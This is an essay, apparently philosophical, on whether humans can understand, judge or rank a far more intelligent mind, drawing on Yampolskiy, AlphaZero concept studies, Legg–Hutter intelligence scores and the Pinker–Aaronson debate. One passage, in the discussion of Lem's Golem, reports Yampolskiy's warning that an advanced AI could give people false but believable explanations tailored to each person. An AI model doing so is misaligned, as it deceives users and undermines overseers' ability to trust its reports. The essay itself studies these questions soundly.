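The popular form of the argument rests on the analogy that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to ants. An ant crossing a kitchen floor doesn't know it is in a house and can't judge the architect. An ant has about 250,000 neurons by common estimates, so if we have 10¹¹, we have 400,000 times as many. A machine with a million times our memory would exceed us by a larger factor.

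Vinge preferred to compare us with rabbits, robins and chimpanzees, but his conclusion was similar. He reported that science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine a world with superhuman minds. He ended his essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension.

The analogy with ants is circular. We have 400,000 times as many neurons as ants, and ants can't understand us, but it doesn't follow that we couldn't understand a mind larger than ours by the same factor. Unlike ants, we also wonder whether larger minds would be cleverer than ours. McGinn described an imaginary mind that could only form ideas of what it had perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, but it might still notice that the physical world needed explaining and remain permanently puzzled.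 If larger minds are beyond us, our position is more like that mind's, or the chess-watching child's, than the ant's.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to replace the analogy with a proof. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, he drew on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more letters than pigeonholes, at least two letters must share a pigeonhole. A human mind has a finite number of possible states. Some possible minds have far more, so a person can't have a separate mental state to represent each state of such a mind. He concluded that people can never fully understand these minds.

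The counting is correct, but no one needs full understanding in this sense. A data centre that stores 10¹⁸ bytes has far more possible states than a brain, which Bostrom estimates stores 5 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Engineers still understand how the data centre works, because they know the rules its parts follow and don't have to list its states.

Yampolskiy's other argument is about explanations. Suppose a bank's neural network weighs a hundred facts about each person who applies for a loan. If the bank gives an applicant all hundred facts and their weights, the explanation is accurate but useless to him. He can understand an explanation that gives only the two most important facts, but it leaves out 98 others that might have changed the decision. Yampolskiy compares an explanation that is both short and exact to a computer file compressed without losing information, and mathematicians have proved that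 some files can't be compressed this way.

Most files can't be made much shorter, because there are too few shorter files for each to have its own. Of all strings of a given length made from 0s and 1s, fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. But most of those strings look random. Texts, pictures and descriptions of machines compress well because they are full of regularities, and a mind's design probably would be too, especially if its makers built it from millions of copies of the same part. The proof shows that a large mind could make some decisions that have no short, exact explanation. It doesn't show how many, or whether an approximate explanation would be good enough, as it is for doctors, who understand how a heart works without an exact account of every cell.

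Stanisław Lem's novel *Golem XIV* (1981) imagines an encounter with a much larger mind. The American military builds a series of increasingly intelligent computers, and the fourteenth announces that it has no interest in strategy. It lectures to scientists instead. Golem tells them that it has no personality of its own and adopts one to talk to people. It describes higher levels of intelligence, separated by zones that a mind can enter without knowing whether it will come out again. Eventually it stops speaking, and the humans never learn whether it has risen to a higher level or broken down.

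Nearly everything Golem's listeners believe about its inner workings comes from what it chooses to tell them in terms they can follow, as we would expect from the presumption argument. They also can't be sure that what it tells them is true. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could give people false but believable explanations, each suited to what a particular person can understand.

### Judging by results

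The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that we have to model a mind before we can judge it. We may need a model to judge a mind's design, but we often judge how well a mind performs without knowing how it works.

A chess player can even rank programs that all play far better than he does. Under the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, someone rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Suppose a man plays two programs, one rated 1,000 points above him and the other 1,400. He can expect about one point in 300 games against the weaker program and one in 3,000 against the stronger, so he would have to play for years to tell them apart. But if he lets them play each other, the stronger one should score about 91 points in 100 games, and he only needs to know what counts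 as a win to see which is better.

Yudkowsky made a related point about prediction in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He couldn't predict the moves of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because anyone who could do so reliably would play as well as Kasparov. But he could predict that Kasparov would beat him. Similarly, if a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict each turn, but you can be fairly confident you'll get there.

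Both predictions depend on knowing what the other person wants. If you don't know whether your friend is driving to the airport or the beach, you can't predict where she will end up, even if you know she is a good driver. Similarly, we may be able to predict that a much larger mind will succeed, without being able to predict how, but only if we know its goal. Otherwise, we can't predict where it will end up and might not recognise success if we saw it.

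In a second exchange with Pinker, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), Aaronson defended superintelligence as a coherent concept, by which he meant only that we could recognise an instance of it. His example was a being whose understanding exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's. Pinker had compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone could define and would recognise on sight but which no real creature is likely to have, and Aaronson took this as a concession. Pinker answered that being able to recognise something was a poor standard for science, since someone could just as easily claim that he would recognise a square circle.

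Pinker is right that we can be wrong about what we would recognise, but there was evidence of von Neumann's ability that did not depend on imagination. Most people who believed he was a genius could not follow his work and relied on other mathematicians, who could check his proofs. The being in Aaronson's example might far surpass even the best mathematicians, so it matters how far they could check results they could not have discovered themselves.

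### Checking and finding

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone who tries to split 8,051 into two primes by testing the primes in order will succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Someone given 83 and 97 needs only one multiplication to check that their product is 8,051.

The difference between finding an answer and checking it grows quickly with the size of the problem. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by hand would take a person about 90,000 single-digit multiplications and a lot of addition, perhaps a few days' work. But no known method would let ordinary computers recover the primes from their product within that person's lifetime. Finding the answer requires a search through many candidates, but anyone checking it has only one to look at. Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved it, that for some problems this difference would remain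 however clever the search. Yampolskiy, too, accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating one, though he thinks both could require more than any person has.

A decision can be hard to check even when it comes with a proof. Yampolskiy suggests that the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it was correct, and gives the example of a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. Such a proof must include an answer to each of the opponent's possible replies, and the opponent replies eleven times. With three legal replies each time, there are 177,147 lines of play, which a person could check in about two days at one per second. With thirty, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, which would take more than 500 million years.

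People can give much of this work to a computer. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and checks that each step follows from the rules. The checking part can be small and simple, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. People could use Lean to confirm that these proofs were valid without knowing how the system had found them.

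We can therefore be sure of a result that nobody understands. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to find out whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, more than any person could read, but a program checked it. It gives no insight into why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

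Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means, because a proof assistant will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People can do this for the colouring problem because the question is simple, even though the proof is not. If a larger mind proved a theorem whose statement we couldn't understand, a proof assistant could confirm that the proof was valid, but we wouldn't know what the larger mind had proved.

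### Teaching grandmasters

A correct answer reveals little about the mind that found it. Someone who says that 8,051 is 83 times 97 may have tried every prime in order, remembered the answer or made a lucky guess. Researchers have to examine a mind's internal workings to learn about its design, and they have done this with one of the strongest chess-playing systems ever built.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that looks ahead. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the activity inside the network. So we can describe at least part of what AlphaZero knows in terms that chess players already use.

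Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that humans don't already have. They criticised researchers for trying to fit all machine knowledge into existing human knowledge, which is much the same complaint as the one about guessing in our own terms. To avoid this, they started from the choices AlphaZero made and did not specify in advance which concepts to look for.

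For each position they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score as the rejected ones at every step:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred and rejected lines, and keeping ‖*v*‖₁ small makes most of the weights in *v* zero. Each *v* is a candidate concept that the preferred line has more of than the rejected line. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the researchers reversed the inequality.

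Most candidates were useless because they represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position. Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the relevant positions. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest, which could be reconstructed just as well from the network's activity on human games as from its activity on AlphaZero's own. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates survived both steps.

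Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
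|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 47 per cent afterwards. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king's defences, so White could later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Most players would never consider this exchange, because they count a queen as nine points and a knight and bishop together as six.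 The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four new ones afterwards.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, described AlphaZero's knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The evidence doesn't support such a broad claim, and the 2025 version presents the experiment with the grandmasters as a proof of concept. Four grandmasters is a very small sample. No comparison group of grandmasters studied other AlphaZero games, so the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. The new puzzles may also have been easier than the old ones. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the test measured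 agreement with AlphaZero.

They had also selected the concepts partly because a weaker network could learn them. This was sensible if the aim was to help chess players, but it means we can't use the study to determine whether AlphaZero has concepts that no person could learn.

Nobody managed to say exactly what the grandmasters had learned. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop move, but admitted that it wasn't clear what its two example puzzles had in common. They added that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like familiar ones, because the words already have meanings. The claim that we can only describe other minds in our own terms is therefore partly right. But the grandmasters improved without a good description, because they learned from examples.

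AlphaZero is also not a much larger mind than ours. The largest layer that Schut and colleagues analysed has 16,384 units. If the network has about twenty layers of that size, it has about 330,000 units, which is not many more than the number of neurons in an ant. Units and neurons are different things, and AlphaZero's search adds a great deal to its strength. Still, the experiment shows only that people can learn something from a system much better than they are at one game. We don't know whether they could also learn from a mind much larger than ours in every respect.

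### Superiority and how it works

The objection that it is presumptuous to judge a much larger mind risks undermining itself, because anyone who calls a mind incomparably greater than ours has already compared the two. If we could know nothing about much larger minds, we couldn't rule out that a planet-sized computer was only doing arithmetic, so we couldn't know that its thoughts were beyond us.

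Defenders of the charge can rightly reply that there is no contradiction in knowing that a mind is superior without knowing what makes it so. The child in Edward's example will never see how one player could have forced checkmate, but knows it was possible because the other player resigned and both of them confirm it. Nagel likewise thought we could have reason to believe in facts that we can't state.

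But even if we accept this reply, some comparisons are justified. The child is not presumptuous to conclude that the players are better at chess. The charge of presumption can be made only against people who make claims about how a larger mind works. To show that one mind outperforms another, we need a task, an agreed way to score it and the results. We also need evidence of what happens inside the better mind to show whether it does better because it has concepts we lack or because it is merely a faster version of us. Researchers get such evidence when they alter a network's activity and observe what changes.

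People who consider larger minds incomprehensible often make claims of this more demanding kind. Vinge found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, yet he predicted that such minds would copy and merge parts of themselves, and that their world would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil. He may be right, but he would have no grounds for these predictions if such minds were really incomprehensible to us.

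Being unable to understand a mind is also no reason to think it superior. A program that chooses its chess moves at random will also baffle a grandmaster looking for a plan behind them. We can tell it apart from AlphaZero because it loses. Once Golem stops speaking, Lem's scientists have no more results to judge it by, so they can't tell whether it has risen far above them or broken down.

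## Whether intelligence has a single scale

AlphaZero ranks above a program that moves at random because the rules of chess determine who won. A ranking by intelligence would have to cover many tasks. Calling a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person also requires a measure of how much more intelligent it is, which a ranking doesn't provide.

### Order, differences and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the statements they support. The finishing order of a race shows who came before whom, but not by how much. Celsius temperatures can also be compared by their differences, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Masses can also be compared by ratio, because zero means no mass and an object with twice the mass in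 kilograms also has twice the mass in pounds.

Calling one mind "more intelligent" than another requires only a ranking. The claim that a superintelligence would be as far above us as we are above ants requires a scale on which the gaps between minds can be compared, and "twice as intelligent" requires a zero that stands for no intelligence. Elo ratings in chess have meaningful differences but not meaningful ratios. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave all the predicted results unchanged, so a player rated 2,800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400.

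Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* criticises people in the AI industry for assuming that intelligence comes in amounts. One example is the claim by OpenAI head Sam Altman that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Altman also wrote about the value of "linearly increasing intelligence", a phrase that makes sense only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of intelligence.

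Suppose three models use 10, 100 and 1,000 units of resources. Altman's rule, with logarithms to base 10, gives them intelligence scores of 1, 2 and 3, which are equally spaced. Measuring intelligence by the resources themselves gives scores of 10, 100 and 1,000, and the second gap is ten times the first. Both measures put the models in the same order, so the order can't show which is right. Altman's rule might still be useful if equal steps on it predicted equal gains in something else, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

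Performance on a single task can often be compared as a ratio. If one machine factors numbers in half the time another needs, it is exactly twice as fast at factoring. It is harder to combine factoring, translation, navigation and every other task into a single measure.

### The Legg–Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to combine all tasks into one number in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is a task together with its surroundings. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The version of the score in Leike and Hutter (2015), *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, comes to this:

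Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*ν*)) × *V*(*π*, *ν*), summed over all computable environments *ν*

- *π* is the agent's policy, a rule that gives its next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards.
- *ν* is one environment.
- *V*(*π*, *ν*) is the reward that the agent can expect over its lifetime in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Later rewards can count for less than earlier ones.
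- *K*(*ν*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen universal computer.
- 2^(−*K*(*ν*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

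The highest possible score belongs to an imaginary agent called AIXI, the ideal learner with which Genewein and colleagues compared language models. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and initially considers simpler ones more likely. It revises these probabilities as it learns, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test from the score, though they note that it is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a program can get ever closer to it without ever finishing.

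Genewein and colleagues use the score to describe a continuum of machine intelligence. The continuum includes, in ascending order, a machine that roughly matches the median human at most cognitive tasks, a superintelligence, and AIXI, the theoretical maximum. They assign no numbers to the first two and say they don't use the score literally. They argue that because the score is continuous, they don't need to say exactly where superintelligence begins, so long as it is well above human level. They also expect the score to rise smoothly with computing power, given ideal algorithms, although a real system's abilities may be very uneven compared with ours.

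Even with the weights fixed, twice the score does not mean twice the intelligence. Leike and Hutter point out that no agent can score exactly 0, because the sum includes an environment that always gives the full reward. The lowest score belongs to an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible. This agent has to predict its surroundings as well as AIXI does, so its low score does not show a lack of intelligence. The weights can also be chosen so that acting at random scores ½. An agent that scores 0.4 then does worse than chance, and one that scores 0.8 isn't twice as intelligent. Like temperatures in Celsius, scores can be compared by their differences but not by their ratios. A difference of 0.1 is a tenth of the full reward, averaged over all environments according to their weights.

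### How the ranking depends on the weights

Even with only two environments, the weights can determine which agent scores higher, for example if agent A does very well in the first and badly in the second, while agent B does moderately in the first and well in the second.

| | First environment | Second environment | Score with weights ½ and ¼ | Score with weights ¼ and ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
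| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A ranks higher with one set of weights and B with the other. A is ahead only if the first environment has more than 1.2 times the weight of the second.

Weights of ½ and ¼ correspond to programs of one and two bits, but a program's length depends on the computer's language. Chess is a very simple environment in a language with a built-in command for it, but takes many lines to describe in most others. Choosing another universal computer can therefore swap the two weights.

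Mathematicians usually answer this worry by pointing out that any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing computers adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description. The change does little harm to pure prediction, because a predictor with a poor starting point makes only a limited number of extra mistakes before the evidence corrects it. But nothing corrects the weights in an intelligence score. If the translation program is 100 bits long, an environment's weight can change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

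An agent is also worse off than a predictor, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it starts out wrongly believing that an action would be disastrous, it may never try that action and so never discover the mistake.

Leike and Hutter proved how severe these problems can be. To make AIXI look unintelligent, they define an environment in which its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. They give this environment a weight of 0.999 and divide the remaining 0.001 among all the others. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

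They can also give almost any agent a score close to the maximum. They use an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but gives it no further reward once it deviates. If this environment has enough weight, the policy's score can be arbitrarily close to the highest possible, even if the policy is to do nothing. An AIXI agent built with such weights as its starting beliefs can score close to the minimum on the original scale.

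With other weights, all agents get the same score. For agents whose reward counts only over a limited number of steps, Leike and Hutter describe a computer on which every program begins by scrambling the agent's actions for that whole period. The agent's actions then have no effect on its expected reward, so AIXI scores the same as an agent that chooses its actions by flipping a coin.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that an agent's Legg-Hutter intelligence score is "entirely subjective". The range of possible scores can also have a gap. If an environment in which the first action decides between full reward and none has a weight of 0.999, no agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999.

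### Looking for the right weights

These computers may seem absurd choices that nobody would make. Leike and Hutter agree that they should be considered unnatural, and hope that their results will help others find a natural one, but nobody has managed to say what makes a universal computer natural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by imagining a random walk among computers, which is more likely to move from one computer to another if the first can imitate the second with a short program. If the walk had settled into a stable pattern, the most frequently visited computers would have had a claim to be natural, but it does not settle.

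A simpler idea is to allow only computers that can imitate some ordinary computer, and be imitated by it, with a short program. This leaves open which computer is the ordinary one. It may also exclude too few computers. For example, one computer might make AIXI follow a fixed policy whenever it expects a reward of more than 0.001. Programs written for the ordinary computer need only about ten extra bits to run on this one. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends partly on the length of the policy's description, which is short for a policy like "do nothing".

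*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that intelligence has to do with how well an agent decides in many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's reason for giving simple environments more weight. They appealed to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Even someone who accepts the razor can question this use of it, because a simple task isn't more important just because a simple hypothesis is more likely to be true. For example, a doctor's diagnosis doesn't matter less when the disease is complicated.

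Genewein and colleagues say that the choice of computer is often considered irrelevant in the limit but may matter in practice. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the score to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. This is sensible, and it would remove environments designed only to punish AIXI's first move. But the weights would then come from people's judgement of what matters, and people disagree about that. Those who think agent A's environment matters more would still rank the two agents differently from those who think agent B's does.

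The Legg–Hutter score can be used to compare the intelligence of two minds only after somebody has chosen how much weight to give each environment. Once the weights are fixed, the score is exact. The choice of weights matters when two minds have very different strengths, as a human and a planet-sized computer might well have, but hardly matters when one does about equally well in everything and the other does badly in everything.

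### Kelly and the ladder

Kelly argues on The Technium that no choice of weights could be right, because intelligence is a collection of many kinds of thinking. He compares the idea of a single scale to the old ladder of evolution, with bacteria at the bottom and humans at the top. Biologists now draw evolution as a disc branching outwards from a common origin, with every living species on the rim, because all of them, cockroaches and humans included, have been evolving for the same length of time. Kelly lists eight animals, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence for ranking them in a single order of intelligence.

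The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because species on the rim are equal in the length of their ancestry but may differ greatly in other respects. A cheetah and a tortoise are equally evolved, but the cheetah runs faster. Kelly's example of the eight animals is stronger, since researchers who tested them on memory, navigation and tool use would probably rank them in several different orders.

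He also expects that no single machine will ever do everything better than we do, because an engineer "cannot optimize every dimension". A Swiss army knife does each job worse than a tool made for it. After two centuries of industry, different machines beat us at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on gwern.net that replies to Kelly and to Hoel, accepts that trade-offs exist but denies that they protect us. A general machine may have to be worse than the best specialised machines, but it doesn't have to match them to outdo people. The essay gives several reasons why our abilities may be far below what is possible. Brains are limited by energy and the birth canal, as Aaronson noted, and also by noisy cells that need constant upkeep. They also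 evolved largely to handle life in a group, where being likeable can help more than being right.

Hoel had described mental abilities as sliders, where raising most of them lowers others. The essay's reply is that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others. Hoel sees evidence of a trade-off in the rare savants who excel at one thing and struggle elsewhere, but some savants have no notable deficits. A machine could also switch off a way of thinking when it got in the way, whereas a person with an excellent memory cannot switch it off when it interferes with creativity.

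This is a good answer to the claim that no machine could beat us at everything, but it doesn't refute Kelly's other claim, that there is no single quantity such a machine would have more of. The essay doesn't try to defend such a quantity. It proposes counting only the skills an agent needs to predict and influence the actual world, and acknowledges that we don't know very well which skills those are.

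It is hard to test intelligence without choosing which abilities to measure, even when the test is meant to avoid human standards. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London describes a test of how well a system finds the key features of data and predicts whatever is not random. He wanted the test to be independent of what we expect from an intelligent human. Some newer language models did worse on it than older ones. In the same months, language models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Ranking the same models by Zenil's test and by mathematical results can therefore give different orders, and both are reasonable things to measure.

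### Can the human scale be extended?

Psychologists have a number that seems to measure general intelligence in people. Scores on tests of abilities such as vocabulary, memory and reasoning are correlated, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. Psychologists use these correlations to calculate *g*, the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, this sum accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in both. If they are uncorrelated, it accounts for only half, and no weighted sum accounts for more than any other.

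Pinker has defended *g* as a measure of differences between people. According to Aaronson, the blogger and mathematician Sarah Constantin asked why it should then stop making sense just above the cleverest human. *g* is related to physical features of the brain, such as the thickness of the cortex, so it may measure something of wider significance. She was asking Pinker to extend it well beyond the highest level so far seen in people, but not without limit.

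Pinker answered that *g* is a statistical summary with no theory behind it. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines tend to have better suspension and sound systems, so the magazine can rate them on a single scale. But the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and no one could design a "supervehicle" by extending it. He added that if a very high IQ were enough for superintelligence, it would have existed since the 1970s, when short programs could already beat people at recalling strings of digits and matching them to symbols.

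Among people, a good memory for digits is a sign of other abilities, but a program that recalls a million digits may not know a single word. If researchers tested a group made up of people, calculators and squirrels, most of the correlations between abilities would vanish, and a total score weighted to suit people would mean very little. IQ also measures only where someone stands among other people. An IQ of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, and 76 billion is about nine times the number of people alive.

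So Constantin's suggestion is plausible for minds built much like ours, such as a person with a slightly larger and faster brain, but much less plausible for minds of a different design. We would have to find out whether the abilities of such minds correlate. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, suggested that arguments about *g* may have led people to assume that they do. Critics of *g* often made poor objections, and people who rejected those objections may have come to think of intelligence as a real quantity, with people, animals and machines all somewhere on its scale.

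### Pinker and Aaronson on general intelligence

Pinker's objection to a single scale goes beyond *g*. In his first exchange with Aaronson, he defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team that wants to win is stupid for a team that wants to lose, and one that suits professional rules may fail under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He therefore thought we should expect better and better gadgets rather than one general superintelligence.

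Pinker's definition of intelligence is nearly the same as Legg and Hutter's, but he disagrees with them about averaging over goals and environments. He doesn't prove that averaging is illegitimate. After Leike and Hutter's results, he only needs to ask where the weights come from.

His forecast about gadgets has held up less well. He asked who would care whether the best driver of cars was also a good babysitter. Since then, developers have found it worthwhile to build single models that do many unrelated things. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) credits AI with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solutions to open mathematical problems, top marks in graduate courses and a growing share of the world's programming.

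Aaronson had predicted something like this with an analogy. One device now plays music, keeps a calendar, orders food and does difficult calculations, but a sceptic in the nineteenth century might have asked why anyone would expect that, as if a single "superpower" lay behind all these tasks. Aaronson also asked what would remain of Pinker's view once machines could do everything important that we can do, much better than we do.

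The analogy supports the idea of a general machine better than it supports a general scale. We all recognise a general-purpose computer, but no single number ranks computers, because one may have a faster processor and another more memory. A reviewer who wants to rank them has to decide what the buyer needs. Aaronson never claimed to have a formula for such a ranking, and he doesn't need one. A machine that beats us at everything important would be superior to us however we weighted each ability.

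### LeCun and Hassabis

Two AI researchers had a similar argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in an interview that there was no such thing as general intelligence. He thought human intelligence was highly specialised and only seemed general because we can't conceive of the problems we can't solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but Hassabis thought a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

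LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary. He granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything, but thought that people were hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He supported this with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A yes-or-no question about what we see assigns an answer to each pattern, so the number of possible questions is 2 raised to a power that has 301,030 digits. Describing every connection in a brain takes at most about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the number of possible brains is at most 2 raised to a power that has only 16 digits. Brains could therefore be wired to answer only a tiny fraction of the possible questions.

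The arithmetic is right, but it would make any mind look specialised. With a million times as much memory, the power would have 22 digits instead of 16, still far fewer than 301,030. Almost all of these questions also have answers with no pattern, so the only way to answer one is to look it up in an impossibly large table. Nobody has a use for such questions, and a count that includes them can't distinguish a person from a calculator.

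Hassabis's sense of "general" has the opposite weakness. It covers any system that can learn every computable task, however slowly, so it doesn't distinguish such systems from one another. To compare a person with a much larger mind, we need a much smaller set of tasks than LeCun's and some limit on time and memory.

### A partial order

One can rank minds on such a set of tasks without deciding how much weight each task gets. In a partial order, one mind ranks above another if it does at least as well on every task that matters and better on at least one. If each mind does better than the other on some task, neither ranks higher.

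Agents A and B are not comparable in this sense. But an agent C that scored 0.95 in the first environment and 0.85 in the second would rank above both, and would have a higher total than either with any positive weights. Conversely, a mind that came out ahead with every set of positive weights would have to do at least as well on every task, because otherwise we could put nearly all the weight on a task where it did worse. The partial order therefore contains exactly the rankings that hold with every set of positive weights. This avoids the difficulty that Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised, that every set of weights involves arbitrary choices.

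It also requires less information from the scores. To say that one mind translates at least as well as another, we need to know which translations are better, but not by how much. We can judge poetry and chess the same way, without deciding how many points in one are worth a point in the other.

Someone has to choose the tasks, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent ranks above any other if the tasks include every computable environment. Their proof uses what they call "buddy environments", each of which favours one agent over another. They find the first situation in which the two agents would act differently, then define an environment that leads up to it and rewards one agent's choice forever while punishing the other's. AIXI does not rank above an agent that does nothing, because some environments reward doing nothing. Kelly's squirrel also has buddy environments, as does a stone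 if we count it as an agent.

So a useful list has to leave things out. It might consist of the tasks of human interest that Genewein and colleagues suggest, or the skills that help an agent influence the world. Neither choice is neutral, but disagreement about the list has limited consequences. If one mind ranks above another, adding tasks to the list may make the two incomparable, but it can't reverse their order.

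### When a larger mind would rank above ours

Two minds are easiest to rank when the larger one does everything the smaller one does and more. Aaronson's sped-up Einstein gives the same answers as the real one sooner, so he ranks higher on any list of tasks where finishing early is never a disadvantage. This holds however much speed contributes to intelligence. A much larger mind that contained a working copy of a person could also use the copy whenever the copy was likely to do better than the rest of the system. The larger mind would rank above that person if it recognised those occasions and if consulting the copy took too little time to matter.

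Kelly's argument about machines looks different if we consider combining them. A calculator is better than we are at arithmetic and worse at conversation, so neither ranks above the other overall. But it could be connected to a system that is better than we are at conversation and worse at arithmetic, with a third part that sends each question to the right system. The combination would rank above us on both tasks, although neither system does alone. A larger mind has room for many such parts. The third part is often the hardest to get right, and the combination loses its advantage when questions go to the wrong system.

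Uneven abilities easily prevent a ranking if one mind must do better at every task to rank higher. If two minds are evenly matched and their results on different tasks are unrelated, the chance that one or the other wins all of ten tasks is 1 in 512. A machine with a 99 per cent chance of beating a person at each task would win all of a hundred unrelated tasks about 37 per cent of the time, and all of a thousand about once in 23,000 times. Results are usually related, as they are among people, which makes winning every task more likely. But a long enough list will probably still include something that a vastly superior mind does slightly worse.

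Some of these exceptions would matter and others would not. A planet-sized mind that needed a second to reach a joint decision would lose to a child at catching a ball, unless one of its regions could make the catch on its own. It might also be worse than we are at guessing what a tired person wants to hear, which we can do partly because we are people ourselves. Whether it ranked above us would depend on whether such guessing counts as a test of intelligence or only of resemblance to us.

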